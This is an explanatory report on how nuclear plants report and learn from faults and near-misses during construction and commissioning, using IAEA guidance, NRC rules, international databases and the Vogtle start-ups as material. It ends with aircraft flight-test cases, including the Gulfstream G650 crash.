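US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) at the end of 1979. It inspects its members' plants and shares event reports among them. WANO, which utilities set up in 1989 after Chernobyl, does similar work worldwide. Both belong to the companies that run the plants.

Governments share event reports through their own system, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). The Nuclear Energy Agency, which serves mostly wealthy countries, started it around 1980, and the IAEA opened a parallel system to its own members in 1983. The two agencies now run the IRS together. Each country has a coordinator, usually at the regulator, who chooses which events to report. The Nuclear Energy Agency also keeps a separate database of construction experience.

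A 1995 event at the Bruce plant in Canada is an example of what gets reported to the IRS. A relay stuck, and a 114-tonne trolley carrying a fuelling machine with 16 used fuel bundles ran past its stopping point until the motor cut out. The trolley severed one cable and shorted another, but the fuel stayed cool. According to the IAEA, at least three earlier low-level events or near-misses could have revealed the faulty relay or the weakness in the trolley's design. A plant has to catch events like those earlier ones itself.

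### The IAEA's commissioning guides

The IAEA's 2014 guide to commissioning, known as SSG-28, replaced one from 2003. The IAEA kept most of the technical content but gave more attention to the roles of the regulator and the operating organisation.

In paragraph 3.68 of the 2014 guide, the IAEA recommends "proper systems" for reporting and analysing abnormal events, human errors and near-misses during commissioning. Plants should use the lessons to improve the test programme, the operating procedures and the simulator, to train commissioning staff and future operators, and to consider whether the design needs to change. People who write a test procedure should first look at what went wrong at reactors already running.

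Other paragraphs assign the work:

- The commissioning group sets up a procedure for analysing unexpected events and sends the results to the designers and the operating group.
- Designers and manufacturers help to analyse those events, and their contracts should specify this duty.
- When one group hands a system to the next, the package of documents includes its failure and incident reports.
- The operating organisation keeps the test results and the records of deviations for as long as the plant exists.

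If a contract does not oblige the manufacturer's engineers to help with an investigation, the plant may have to pay extra for their time or investigate without them.

A second guide, SSG-50, covers operating experience feedback, the industry's process for collecting, analysing and passing on lessons from events. The IAEA's 2018 revision extended this process to every stage from design to decommissioning, so a plant should have its reporting programme in place from the beginning rather than wait for the first fuel. Staff should also record why they decide that a significant event elsewhere does not apply to their plant, and a difference in design is not enough reason on its own.

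Both guides are advice. The IAEA describes the commissioning guide as a set of recommendations, and the guide uses the word "should". The agency's safety requirements use "shall", but even these bind a plant only when its government or regulator adopts them.

The IAEA is revising the requirements that these guides support. Requirement 7 in a 2025 draft of its *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* obliges the operating organisation to encourage the reporting of all events, including low-level events and near-misses, and to analyse them for precursors and trends. An earlier edition already required it to encourage such reports. Requirement 33, on commissioning, covers hold points, non-conformances and the review of each phase, but does not mention near-misses.

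A regulator could still argue that the duty applies during commissioning, because the document as a whole covers that stage. But Requirement 7 refers to "plant personnel", and many people on a commissioning site work for contractors. The IAEA could settle the question by moving the substance of paragraph 3.68 into Requirement 33.

### What US law requires before and after fuel loading

In the United States a plant's legal duties change when it receives permission to load fuel.

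During construction, the rule is section 50.55(e) of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Conditions of construction permits, early site permits, combined licenses, and manufacturing licenses*. It applies to a defect or a breach of the regulations that could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a loss of a safety function serious enough to greatly reduce the protection of the public. It also applies to a significant breakdown in quality assurance that could have produced a defect, even if it did not.

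The company has 60 days from discovery to evaluate the problem or send the NRC an interim report. It has another five working days to tell a director or other responsible officer, who must notify the NRC within two days and send a written report within 30. A company that used every day allowed could take about ten weeks to give the first notice, and a plant can pass a hold point in that time.

Suppliers have nearly the same duties and deadlines under the section of Part 21 titled *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* (Code of Federal Regulations). A supplier that finds it cannot evaluate a problem itself must tell its customers within five working days. The written report to the NRC must list where else the component is in use and what advice the purchasers have received. The NRC first published Part 21 in June 1977, three months before the valve stuck at Davis-Besse,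 but the rule did not get the warning about the operators' training to other plants.

Two further rules in the Code of Federal Regulations apply once a plant has an operating licence. For new plants with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, the rules apply once the NRC finds that the finished plant meets its acceptance criteria, a finding required before fuel loading. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets deadlines in hours, and *Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days of discovery. Both rules date from 1983. The written-report rule replaced definitions of a reportable event that had varied from plant to plant.

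| Stage | Examples of what a company must report | First notice to the NRC | Written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and tests without fuel | a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | 2 days after a responsible officer learns of it | 30 days after the officer learns of it |
| After permission to load fuel | a departure from the plant's technical limits to protect the public in an emergency | 1 hour | 60 days after discovery |
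| After permission to load fuel | an unplanned reactor trip during a chain reaction, or unplanned use of emergency cooling | 4 hours | 60 days after discovery |
| After permission to load fuel | a seriously degraded plant, or a fault that could have disabled a safety function | 8 hours | 60 days after discovery |

The stricter rules therefore cover first criticality and all the tests at rising power. A repeat of the 1977 event at Davis-Besse would require a notice within four hours. The later written report would have to list the safety systems the operators had switched on by hand and give the cause of any personnel error, if known.

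Several kinds of event fall below these thresholds. A reactor trip or a start of the emergency cooling need not be reported if it was part of a planned test sequence. The failure of a single component is usually exempt if a backup in the same system was available. Before fuel loading, an operator's mistake must be reported only if it reveals a defect or a breach of the regulations serious enough to meet the construction rule.

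The plant still has to record many of these smaller problems. Its quality assurance programme must promptly identify all conditions adverse to quality, which the NRC says include malfunctions, deviations and non-conformances. Those records stay at the plant, but NRC inspectors can ask to see them.

The legal threshold for reporting events has tended to rise. In *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the NRC cut back reports of events with little or no safety significance. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to abolish immediate notices for all non-emergency events. In *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), the NRC agreed to consider this, but the four- and eight-hour notices were still in force in July 2026.

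Other parts of the regulations are changing faster. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary alternative route to a licence (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). Under the Code of Federal Regulations, companies that take this route also have 60 days to evaluate a possible defect during construction. In July the agency proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules. Its chairman hoped to hold a final vote around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

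A rule from October 2026 lets developers support a commercial licence application with test data from demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. They must identify how the demonstration reactor differs from the commercial one. Some of a design's first surprises will then occur at the demonstration reactor, and the NRC can better judge the test data if someone also recorded the near-misses.

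### One mistake in a pump test

US law set its threshold at significant events, but in 2012 the IAEA advised plants to set their internal threshold as low as practical. An invented example illustrates the two guides and the IAEA's process for low-level events and near-misses.

A new reactor is in its hot tests, without fuel. The crew is about to run auxiliary feedwater pump B, one of the pumps that would supply the steam generators if the normal supply failed. An operator means to open pump B's inlet valve but opens pump A's, a metre away. Pump B starts with no water coming in. After 40 seconds a contractor's engineer hears it rattling and stops it. An inspection finds no damage, so the crew opens the right valve and repeats the test successfully.

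The test record now shows a pass, and only a handful of people know that the operator opened the wrong valve. Reporting the mistake would embarrass the operator and make extra work for the engineer, and both may feel that they have already dealt with it. The IAEA lists these as common obstacles to reporting, along with awkward forms and a belief that nothing will change. It also gives examples of what falls above and below the threshold for reporting. A worker who picks up the wrong radiation badge and swaps it at once is possibly below the threshold, while one who wears the wrong badge into the workplace is probably above it. By the same logic, an operator who reached for the wrong valve and noticed in time might not need to report it, but this operator opened the valve, so the event is reportable.

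The engineer files a report before the end of the shift. It gives the time, the state of the plant and the position of each valve, and includes a photograph of the valves' handwritten paper tags, because somebody might replace them by morning. The engineer writes "the field operator" instead of the person's name. The IAEA recommends that people be able to report anonymously and that contractors have access to the reporting system where it is relevant to them.

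**Screen.** The next day a small group checks the report and passes it to a daily meeting of managers from operations, maintenance, engineering and safety. They choose one of four priorities:

- high, for problems that need immediate attention and perhaps a full root cause analysis;
- moderate, for problems that need a solution soon and often a simpler study of the apparent cause;
- routine, for minor conditions that someone should simply correct;
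- low, for reports that only go into the database.

Most near-misses end up in the last two groups. The managers could call this one routine because the pump is undamaged and the reactor has no fuel, but they also have to consider what could have happened. With fuel in the core, the same mistake could disable a pump needed to remove heat. At Three Mile Island, closed valves kept emergency feedwater from the steam generators in the first minutes of the accident. The managers choose moderate priority and don't allow similar pumps to be started until someone has checked the tags.

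An analyst gives the report the event code "wrong component operated" and the provisional cause code "labelling". Codes let staff search thousands of reports for a pattern, which the NRC could not do in the early 1980s. The list of codes needs to be short enough that similar events get the same code, but long enough to keep unrelated events apart.

Two investigators talk to the crew and find three causes. The construction group handed over the room before fitting permanent labels. The test procedure gave the valve's number but not the letter of its pump. Nobody was required to confirm that the water supply was open before the pump started. The IAEA recommends that investigators look for facts and not assign blame. Managers may still discipline people for recklessness or sabotage, but an operator who misread a paper tag has done neither.

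Each corrective action has an owner and a date. The construction group fits permanent labels, an engineer corrects the procedure, and a second person now checks the valve before each start. The pump's designer considers whether a sensor should stop the pump automatically when no water is coming in. The labels must be in place before the plant can pass the hold point for fuel loading. After ten more pump starts, somebody checks whether the new steps are working.

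Two months later, an analyst looking for trends searches for the same event code and finds nine reports. Six come from rooms that were handed over in the same fortnight. Each had looked minor, but together they show that the handover checklist did not require permanent labels, so the plant changes the checklist. The analyst also notices that one electrical contractor has filed no reports. The IAEA counts a lack of reports as a trend too, because it may mean that people are not looking for problems or do not want to report them.

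**Share.** The plant then decides who else should know, which depends on what each recipient could do with the information.

According to the IAEA, the best-performing plants using this process collect several thousand reports per reactor each year and close many of them without individual correction, because acting on every one would overwhelm the staff. At a two-reactor plant in India, the annual total rose from a few hundred reports to a few thousand after a web form replaced the paper one. The increase was probably too large to reflect greater danger alone, so the number of reports also depends on how easy they are to file.

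IAEA review teams found weaknesses in the reporting and analysis of low-level events and near-misses on 70% of their visits between 2006 and 2010. The IAEA also acknowledged that some of the specialists who run these programmes would find it hard to name a serious event they had clearly prevented, so managers often had to support the work on faith.

### Who learns about the pump

| Recipient | What it would receive | Who can read it |
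|---|---|---|
| Commissioning and operating crews | the report, the new procedure and perhaps a simulator exercise | staff and contractors at the plant |
| Pump designer | the operating conditions, the inspection results and the question about a sensor | the companies under contract |
| NRC, if the plant is American | no formal report, unless the evaluation finds a serious defect | the public, for most formal reports |
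| INPO or WANO | a short account, if other plants could make the same mistake | members |
| IRS | probably nothing, unless the event proves more serious | approved users in participating countries |

If the plant already had fuel, one dry-running pump would usually still be exempt from reporting as long as the other pumps were available. But if the same bad labels had disabled two pumps in that system, the plant would have to send the NRC a written report within 60 days, because a single cause would have put two independent parts of a safety system out of action.

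The INPO, WANO and IRS exchanges are closed to the public. The main argument for this is that staff may describe a mistake more fully if they do not expect to read about it in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and a regulator may send a more detailed account abroad if only specialists will see it. In 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold event reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The court reasoned that the government could lose access to such information if companies expected it to be published.

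When reports are shared only among members, outsiders cannot check whether a company acted on a warning, and some people who need the lesson may never receive it. For instance, a small contractor that installs pumps at several sites may not belong to any group that shares reports. Public reports avoid these problems, but companies have good reason to keep them short and to ask for fewer, as the Nuclear Energy Institute did in 2018.

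### Reviews before the first start-up

A plant may have a well-designed reporting system that nobody uses. Two kinds of outside review, both held before the first fuel is loaded, can reveal this. The IAEA sends a Pre-Operational Safety Review Team if the country's government asks for one, usually in the six months before loading. WANO's reviews usually come later and are required of its members.

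WANO's New Unit Assistance Industry Working Group describes both reviews in *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025). Reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch people work. WANO's reviewers also observe a crew on the simulator. In the first week on site, reviewers look at each department. In the second, they investigate issues that cut across departments, including whether managers can find and fix problems. If they find a gap that threatens nuclear safety, the plant should close it before fuel loading or first criticality, depending on the gap.

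A plant should start preparing about 18 months before the visit by assessing itself against the standards the visitors will use. The hope is that the visitors will find nothing serious. This encourages the plant to find its own faults early, but it also gives managers a reason to make everything look its best for a few weeks.

Independent oversight inside the company lasts much longer. *Independent Oversight of Commissioning in Nuclear New Build Projects* (2024), by WANO's Independent Nuclear Safety Oversight Industry Working Group, recommends setting up the programme no later than the first pour of concrete. Its staff should attend selected tests and examine all results from integrated system tests. They should also count the unfinished items at each handover and track how quickly the builder completes them. At the invented plant, the missing labels should have been listed among those items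 before anyone touched the pump. The overseers report directly to a senior executive, so a commissioning manager who is behind schedule cannot simply overrule them.

Lessons from the outside reviews do not spread easily. The New Unit Assistance Industry Working Group found that nobody had systematically collected what new plants had learned from these reviews. Once the results of its own reviews are no longer restricted, the IAEA shares them through a database with people in the nuclear industry who ask, but newcomers may not know the database exists. WANO keeps its results on a website for members, and a company building its first reactor may not have joined yet.

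## What reports from new reactors show, 2007 to 2026

Plants do not share most near-miss records, but regulators and researchers have studied some of the event reports that are shared. A European network analysed 582 reports of faults that arose before reactors entered service. The Nuclear Energy Agency ran a database of such events, and researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing studied human error during commissioning. In the United States, the event reports from the start-up of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are public, and they show how quickly the company reported faults and what it repaired.

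### Faults found eight years late

The European Clearinghouse is a network of nuclear regulators and technical organisations that reviews event reports. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, runs it from Petten in the Netherlands. As utilities began to build reactors again, the regulators in the network wanted a record of what had gone wrong before. Researchers screened reports up to November 2009 from three collections:

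- 1,090 from the IRS, through which governments share event reports;
- 857 that US plants had sent to the NRC;
- 100 from a Nuclear Energy Agency working group on new reactors.

*Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2011) is based on 582 reports selected from these 2,047. It covers faults from manufacturing, construction and commissioning, including those discovered only after a plant had been running for years.

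Marc Noël and Benoit Zerger of the Joint Research Centre gave the main figures in Nuclear Engineering International. All of the following rest on the relevant IRS reports alone, not on the full 582:

- About 65% of the events had something to do with project management. A third of those involved quality management, and 18% involved subcontractors and suppliers.
- People found more than 75% of the faults by chance.
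- On average, the fault came to light about eight years after commercial operation began.
- On average, 34% were common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables two or more components. For building structures and fire protection the share was above half.

Noël and Zerger call these trends and not accurate statistics, because many reports contained too little about root causes.

The eight-year average describes faults that commissioning missed, so it can't show how many commissioning caught. Suppose a new plant has 100 faults. Its crews find and repair 90 during commissioning, and the other ten are found over the next 16 years. The repaired faults mostly stay in the plant's own records, so the IRS receives reports on only a few of the last ten. Those took eight years to find on average, even though crews found most of the plant's faults during commissioning. The same selection raises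 the share of faults found by chance, because a planned test that finds a fault rarely leads to an international report. On the other hand, the average leaves out every fault that nobody has found yet.

The reports show that missed faults last longest in concrete, pipes and welds, which degrade slowly and get fewer checks than pumps and diesel generators. Plants test pumps and generators regularly, so faults in them appear fairly soon. For concrete, pipes and welds, commissioning is one of the last good chances to find a mistake.

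In some of the cases that Noël and Zerger describe, people found the fault early but then lost track of it. In one case, a contractor reported that steel reinforcement was missing from a structure. A week later the report was closed, although the steel was still missing. A couple of days later, one of the licence holder's inspectors noticed the problem and asked the contractor to correct it. The inspectors changed shift a few hours later without passing the message on, and workers poured the concrete.

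At another plant, testers found incorrect wiring during commissioning. On the vendor's advice, the plant changed its operating documents to match the wiring without analysing whether this was safe, and the wiring stayed wrong for years. Elsewhere, important valves in the containment spray system had been locked shut since the first start-up. Inspectors had judged the valves' position by their stems, which were misleading because the manufacturer had changed them without documenting it. Operators at Three Mile Island had similarly trusted a misleading indicator light.

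Workers forgot to remove temporary parts often enough that the two researchers recommended a separate programme to manage such parts. The forgotten parts included latches inside circuit breakers and a blank flange, a plate that closes off a pipe, downstream of a tank's safety valve in a line that nobody tested.

People had already recorded both the missing steel and the wrong wiring, so a better reporting form would not have helped. The plants lacked a rule that somebody must look at the steel, or analyse the wiring, before closing the record.

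### The ConEx database

The Nuclear Energy Agency set up its working group on new reactors in 2007 so that regulators could share what they learned while overseeing construction. The group's Construction Experience programme (ConEx) included a database of events that only participating regulators could use. The Agency published summaries for everyone else, as it explained when it released its *Second Construction Experience Synthesis Report 2011-2014*.

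The last summary, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Third Construction Experience Synthesis Report* (2024), covers 36 events from nine countries. South Korea submitted the most, followed by Finland, France and the United States. The events date from 1996 to 2017, and at least eight happened during commissioning tests.

One of the most serious events happened at Shin-Kori 1 in South Korea on 17 September 2010, while the crew was raising power towards 50%. An operator mishandled the switch for a valve on the containment spray, a system meant to cool the containment building after an accident. A test engineer in the plant adjusted equipment without the control room's approval. A second valve upstream should have been closed but was open. Reactor coolant sprayed into the building, and the pressure and temperature in the reactor circuit fell rapidly. More than 400 tonnes of borated water came out in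 total. The crew followed the emergency procedures, closed the valve and stabilised the plant, and no radioactivity escaped.

Six weeks later the same reactor tripped during a test of a sudden loss of load. Investigators did not find the root cause, but they found evidence of management pressure that may have led operators to cut corners. The lesson recorded in the database is that the plant should have studied the experience of similar units more thoroughly, because there had been several trips in such tests. In February 2012 another new Korean reactor, Shin-Wolsong 1, tripped at 18% power after part of a valve controller stuck. Similar events had occurred at operating reactors, but the designers had not taken them into account.

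The Nuclear Energy Agency's *First Construction Experience Synthesis Report 2008-2011* (2012) concluded more broadly from the Shin-Kori event that regulators should expect the same safety culture during commissioning as in normal operation. It limited the database to faults from before the first fuel loading, although the Shin-Kori event fell outside that limit. The Agency's later guidelines moved the limit to the start of commercial operation.

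A Slovak entry describes a battery cell that caught fire in August 2016 because the wiring was crossed. Workers were filling it with acid, the last of 216 cells to be filled. More than a year earlier, somebody had found crossed wiring in a different room and written a non-conformance report. The wiring there was corrected, but nobody ordered a check of the other rooms.

### Why regulators sent so few reports

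The Agency acknowledged that regulators had sent about five reports a year, fewer than it expected, and that some countries building reactors had sent none.

The reports may also have been a biased sample. Of the 36 events, 22 affected mechanical components such as valves and pumps. The Agency suggested that these parts may fail more often during construction, that a nuclear plant may contain more of them, or that people may be more willing to report a broken valve than a flawed calculation. It could not distinguish between these explanations from its data, because nobody knew how many faults had gone unreported. It still recommended that regulators consider paying more attention to mechanical components, which is more than the evidence supports.

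Many of the lessons were vague. In 1996, pump controllers failed during the commissioning of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in Japan. The entire recorded lesson is "Operating experiences from digital I&C" (instrumentation and control), which an engineer at another plant could not act on. An American entry about V.C. Summer 3 is far more useful. A manufacturer had put the wrong coating on pipe supports meant for the containment building. In an accident, the coating would have come off as fine particles that could have clogged the strainers the emergency cooling depends on. The recorded lesson is that regulators should check that suppliers use the right coatings inside the containment.

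The lessons also took years to be published. The most recent event in the third report, a wrecked diesel generator crankshaft at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, happened in July 2017. The Agency's regulatory committee approved the report in December 2020, and the published version is dated June 2024. Regulators in the programme could read the entry on the crankshaft sooner, but a builder without access had to wait almost seven years.

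This is discouraging for voluntary sharing in general, because these regulators had fewer reasons for silence than most. They had created the database themselves, the public could not read it, and regulators do not compete for customers. A likely explanation is that the regulator who writes a report does all the work for the benefit of people in other countries. The Agency suggested making reports easier to submit and inviting members to explain how they had used the lessons. The second suggestion would at least show contributors that their reports were being read.

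In 2019 the Agency moved the ConEx data into the IRS. New construction reports were to go there too, and the Agency planned to close the old database, which would leave regulators with one system instead of two. But each country still chooses what to send, so the move does little about missing or vague reports. According to TerraPraxis' *Nuclear construction excellence starts with collaboration*, the Agency held its first conference on nuclear construction in London in June 2025, and Vogtle was among the projects discussed.

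### Coding human errors

Reports of an operator's mistake often describe what the person did without explaining why. Some researchers compare such mistakes using IDHEAS, a method developed for the NRC. It draws on a review of psychological research in which Whaley, Xing and colleagues divided mental work into five functions: detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and working as a team.

An analyst first identifies each human error in a report and then decides which function failed. After that comes the immediate cause, such as a sign the person overlooked, and finally the mental mechanism behind it. The operator in the invented pump test, who opened valve A instead of valve B, could have failed in several ways:

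- The operator misread the paper tag (detecting).
- The operator believed that valve A supplied pump B (understanding).
- The operator knew the right valve but turned the wrong handle (acting).
- The engineer asked for "the inlet valve" without naming the pump (teamwork).

These call for different remedies, such as a better label, more training or a rule for giving instructions. If a report states only that the operator opened the wrong valve, readers can't tell which remedy is needed.

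Zijian Yin and three colleagues at Tsinghua used the method on 311 incident reports from commissioning. Among errors where they could clearly identify the function, 59% were failures of one person's higher mental processing, meaning roughly that the person had reasoned wrongly, not just misperceived or mishandled something. Communication failures within teams were common in every type of commissioning work.

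These results have two serious limitations. The analysts could not code 44% of the items because the reports contained too little information, and the missing cases might differ from the rest. For example, a slip of the hand may be easier to describe in one line than a misunderstanding. The researchers also found agreement between analysts unsatisfactory, so a different team might have produced a different percentage. They recommended a standard format for incident reports. That recommendation is probably the most useful result, since it does not depend on the coding and a plant can act on it before its first test.

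Interviews can uncover some mistakes that were never written up in incident reports. For *Nuclear Power Plant Maintenance and Commissioning Activities From the Perspective of HRA* (2024), Yin, Zhang and colleagues questioned 21 maintenance engineers at a Chinese plant, 19 of whom had also helped to commission it. ("HRA" is human reliability analysis, the study of how likely people are to make errors in a task.) The researchers wanted to know whether data on maintenance errors, which are easier to collect, could also be used for commissioning.

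The engineers described similar errors in both kinds of work, such as operating the wrong piece of equipment or forgetting to undo a temporary change. They mentioned two errors only for commissioning: failing to check that the conditions for a task were in place, and disturbing temporary arrangements because of poor signs.

The working conditions differed more than the errors did. The figures below show how many engineers raised each point.

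| Compared with maintenance, commissioning had | Engineers |
|---|---|
| procedures and diagrams with more errors and changes | 14 |
| other work, especially construction, going on in the same place | 13 |
| more intense work than routine maintenance | 10 |
| looser, more changeable teams | 8 |

Two engineers added that people were less vigilant during commissioning because the work seemed less risky. The Nuclear Energy Agency had warned against this attitude after Shin-Kori. It is reasonable before fuel loading but becomes dangerous afterwards, and a crew may find it hard to change its habits that suddenly.

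Yin and colleagues concluded that one list of error types could serve for both commissioning and maintenance, although an error may be more likely in one than in the other. The evidence is weak. All the engineers worked at one plant and were recalling events from years before. Several errors came up only for maintenance, and the researchers themselves judged that these would also occur in commissioning. Five engineers said there was no radiation during commissioning because the plant had no fuel, so at least some of them were thinking only of the tests before fuel loading.

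### The start-up of Vogtle 3

Vogtle 3 and 4 are Westinghouse AP1000 pressurised water reactors. Southern Nuclear operates both, and Unit 3 was the first AP1000 in the United States. The NRC publishes the event notices that the company sent it during start-up.

Some of the notices describe events with little potential for harm. On 14 January 2023, before the reactor's first chain reaction, an auxiliary boiler tripped during tests. The crew then activated the reactor protection system by hand, as the procedure required. The breakers that this system opens were already open, so the reactor was as safe afterwards as before. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for January 14, 2023* (2023), the company still notified the NRC because the rule covers any such use of the protection system.

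The event of 2 May 2023 had a longer history. Southern Nuclear's *Licensee Event Report 2023-004-00* (2023) traces it back to construction:

1. Workers had left shipping flanges, which cover openings during transport, on pipe connections at the condenser.
2. The flanges blocked the normal path for draining water from the feedwater heaters. Bypass valves had to open and close more often to compensate, and one of them failed.
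3. Water rose in the heaters, which shut off automatically. The operators then tripped the turbine from 75% power.
4. The jolt shook loose solids that had collected in the pipes, and these clogged the strainers in front of all three main feedwater pumps.
5. With feedwater flow lost and the reactor down to 14% power, the operators shut it down by hand. Separate start-up pumps supplied the steam generators, and the safety systems worked as expected.

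The flanges had stayed in place through the handover from construction and every test up to 75% power. If a worker had found them a week earlier, the company would probably not have had to report them to the NRC, because the drains were not a safety system. The law required a report only after the last step in this sequence. NRC inspectors who reviewed the start-up tests from April to June also had no findings (NRC, 2023).

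On 9 July the crew tested how the plant would respond to a sudden loss of its full load. The turbine's valves closed and reopened to keep it from spinning too fast, as they should. This lowered the pressure in a vessel that removes moisture from the steam. The vessel's level gauge works by comparing pressures, so the changing pressure made it show too much water. The control logic tripped the turbine in response, the coolant pumps lost power, and the reactor tripped at 45% power. A change in pressure had also produced a false level reading at Davis-Besse in 1977, but here the automatic response was to shut the plant down.

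The test had found a design fault in the logic, which did not allow for false readings after a loss of load. The company told the NRC about the trip three and a half hours later. Its notice, in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 09, 2023* (2023), reported that the coolant pumps had lost voltage but did not mention the level gauge. People outside the company could learn about the gauge from Southern Nuclear's *Licensee Event Report 2023-005-00* (2023), dated 6 September. Southern Nuclear submitted both written reports 59 days after the event, one day before the deadline.

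### Did Unit 4 use the lessons?

Unit 4 was about nine months to a year behind its twin, so it could benefit from both events.

| Date | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2023 | first criticality announced | |
| May 2023 | trip caused by shipping flanges | hot tests finish |
| 30 June 2023 | written report on the flanges | |
| 9 July 2023 | trip in the loss-of-load test | |
| 28 July 2023 | power tests complete | NRC authorises fuel loading |
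| 31 July 2023 | enters commercial service | |
| August 2023 | | fuel loading begins |
| 6 September 2023 | written report on the false level reading | |
| 14 February 2024 | | first criticality |
| 26 April 2024 | | power tests complete |

The NRC authorised fuel loading at Unit 4 of the Vogtle plant 40 days before it received the second written report. The delay mattered little there because one company ran both reactors, so its engineers did not need to wait for the report. Another company starting up a similar reactor would have had to wait for it or hear about the fault through INPO or WANO.

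After the first trip, Southern Nuclear removed the flanges, repaired the valve and cleaned the strainers. After the second, it changed the turbine software. All of these corrective actions were repairs to Unit 3. Both reports state that the events did not affect Unit 4, but neither records a check of Unit 4's condenser for flanges or a plan to install the new software there. Someone very likely looked, but an outsider cannot confirm it from the reports, and one more line in each would have settled the matter. The company also listed no change to how it tracks shipping covers, although Noël and Zerger had published their warning about forgotten temporary parts more than a decade earlier.

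Indirect evidence suggests that Unit 4 benefited from Unit 3. Southern Company's *Vogtle Unit 3 Goes Into Operation*, a press release from the plant operator's parent, credits lessons from Unit 3 for much faster hot tests at Unit 4. Those tests finished in May 2023, too early to reflect the July trip. The power tests, which came later, were also faster. Unit 4 went from first criticality to the end of its power tests in 72 days, according to Southern Company's *Vogtle Unit 4 reaches initial criticality* (2024) and the NRC's *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4* (2024). Unit 3 had taken 144 days. Corrected faults would explain some of the difference, but so would the team's experience with Unit 3.

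Southern Nuclear also used Unit 3's record to judge a pump failure at Unit 4. In 2023 the motor of one of Unit 4's four coolant pumps failed during testing, and the company replaced the pump with a spare. It considered the failure an isolated event because the four pumps at Unit 3 had run as designed, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 4 start up moved to 2024* (2023). But four good pumps are weak evidence, because if a manufacturing fault affected one pump in five, a set of four would still have no faulty pumps 41% of the time. Engineers could learn more by taking the failed motor apart.

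## Warnings in aircraft testing, 2010 to 2020

Aircraft manufacturers test a new design in two phases. During developmental testing, the company explores how the aircraft flies and collects data. During certification testing, it repeats selected tests under the supervision of a regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has little or no direct role in the first phase, so the company decides how seriously to take an unexpected event.

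In 2010 and 2011 a team at Gulfstream misunderstood two stalls during tests of a new business jet, and a third stall killed four people. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when flight-control software activated by mistake. Boeing staff recorded the result, but congressional investigators found no evidence that the company told the FAA. The same software later contributed to two 737 MAX crashes.

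### Why the G650 stalled early

On 2 April 2011, a crew at Roswell, New Mexico, was testing take-offs in a Gulfstream G650 with one of its two engines idling to simulate an engine failure. As the wheels left the runway, the right wing stalled and its tip hit the runway. The aircraft slid into a concrete structure and burned. The two pilots and two flight test engineers survived the impact but died in the fire. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and published its findings in *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012).

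A wing's lift depends on its angle of attack, which is roughly the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Raising the nose increases this angle, and lift increases with it until the air stops following the top of the wing. Lift then falls, which is called a stall. If one wing stalls first, the aircraft rolls towards that wing.

Close to the runway, the ground changes the airflow around the aircraft, so a wing produces more lift at a given angle but stalls at a smaller one. This "ground effect" fades at a height of about one wingspan, or 100 feet for the G650.

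Gulfstream's engineers estimated the stall angle near the ground by taking the angle for free air and subtracting an allowance. For the accident flight the figures were:

- stall angle in free air: 14.7°
- allowance for ground effect: 1.6°
- predicted stall angle near the ground: 13.1°
- setting of the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's controls to warn of a stall: 12.3°
- angle at which the wing actually stalled: 11.2°

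The stick shaker therefore came on 1.7 seconds after the stall. The allowance was 2° until March 2011, when the lead flight test engineer reduced it based on new flight data. The engineer appears to have assumed that a wing's maximum lift is the same near the ground as in free air. An engineer at another manufacturer had published a similar claim in 2007, and the NTSB found that many in the industry might not know the claim could be wrong.

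### Two earlier rolls

On 16 November 2010 a G650 crew was measuring the lowest speed at which the aircraft could leave the ground. The pilot raised the nose 3° too far, and the aircraft rolled 8° to the right just after lift-off. The other pilot pushed the nose down, and the crew flew on and immediately repeated the test. After the flight, the team agreed informally that the pilot had simply raised the nose too far, and that pilots should practise easier versions of the test first.

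On 14 March 2011, during a take-off with one engine idling, the aircraft again rolled 8° to the right. In the cockpit, the pilots attributed this to a stall. The lead engineer also worried that the wing had stalled, but the recorded angle of attack was only 11.5°, and the engineer believed a stall would need at least 13°. The engineer and a senior test pilot decided instead that the aircraft had slipped sideways. They thought the slip had been worse because the yaw damper, a system that steadies the nose from side to side, was switched off.

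| | November 2010 | March 2011 | April 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation at the time | pilot raised the nose too far | sideways slip without the yaw damper | |
| Angle at which the wing stalled | 11.6° | 11.0° | 11.2° |
| Contact with the runway | none | none | right wingtip |

The first explanation, that the pilot had raised the nose too far, was incomplete because it did not explain why the wing stalled at an angle that should have been safe. In March the team had the right explanation but rejected it because it conflicted with their prediction, even though the roll was evidence that the prediction was wrong. Customer-service staff at Babcock and Wilcox had reasoned similarly in 1977, when they defended the operators' training by relying on the assumption behind it.

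Gulfstream could have checked the prediction with data it already had. After the accident, its engineers compared the forces a simulator predicted for the aircraft with the forces needed to produce its recorded motion. The difference showed a strong, unexpected roll to the right, which indicated a stall. When the NTSB used the same method on the two earlier flights, it found that being close to the ground lowered the stall angle by up to about 3.5°. Subtracting this from 14.7° gives 11.2°, the angle at which the wing stalled in the accident, although the earlier flights used a different flap setting.

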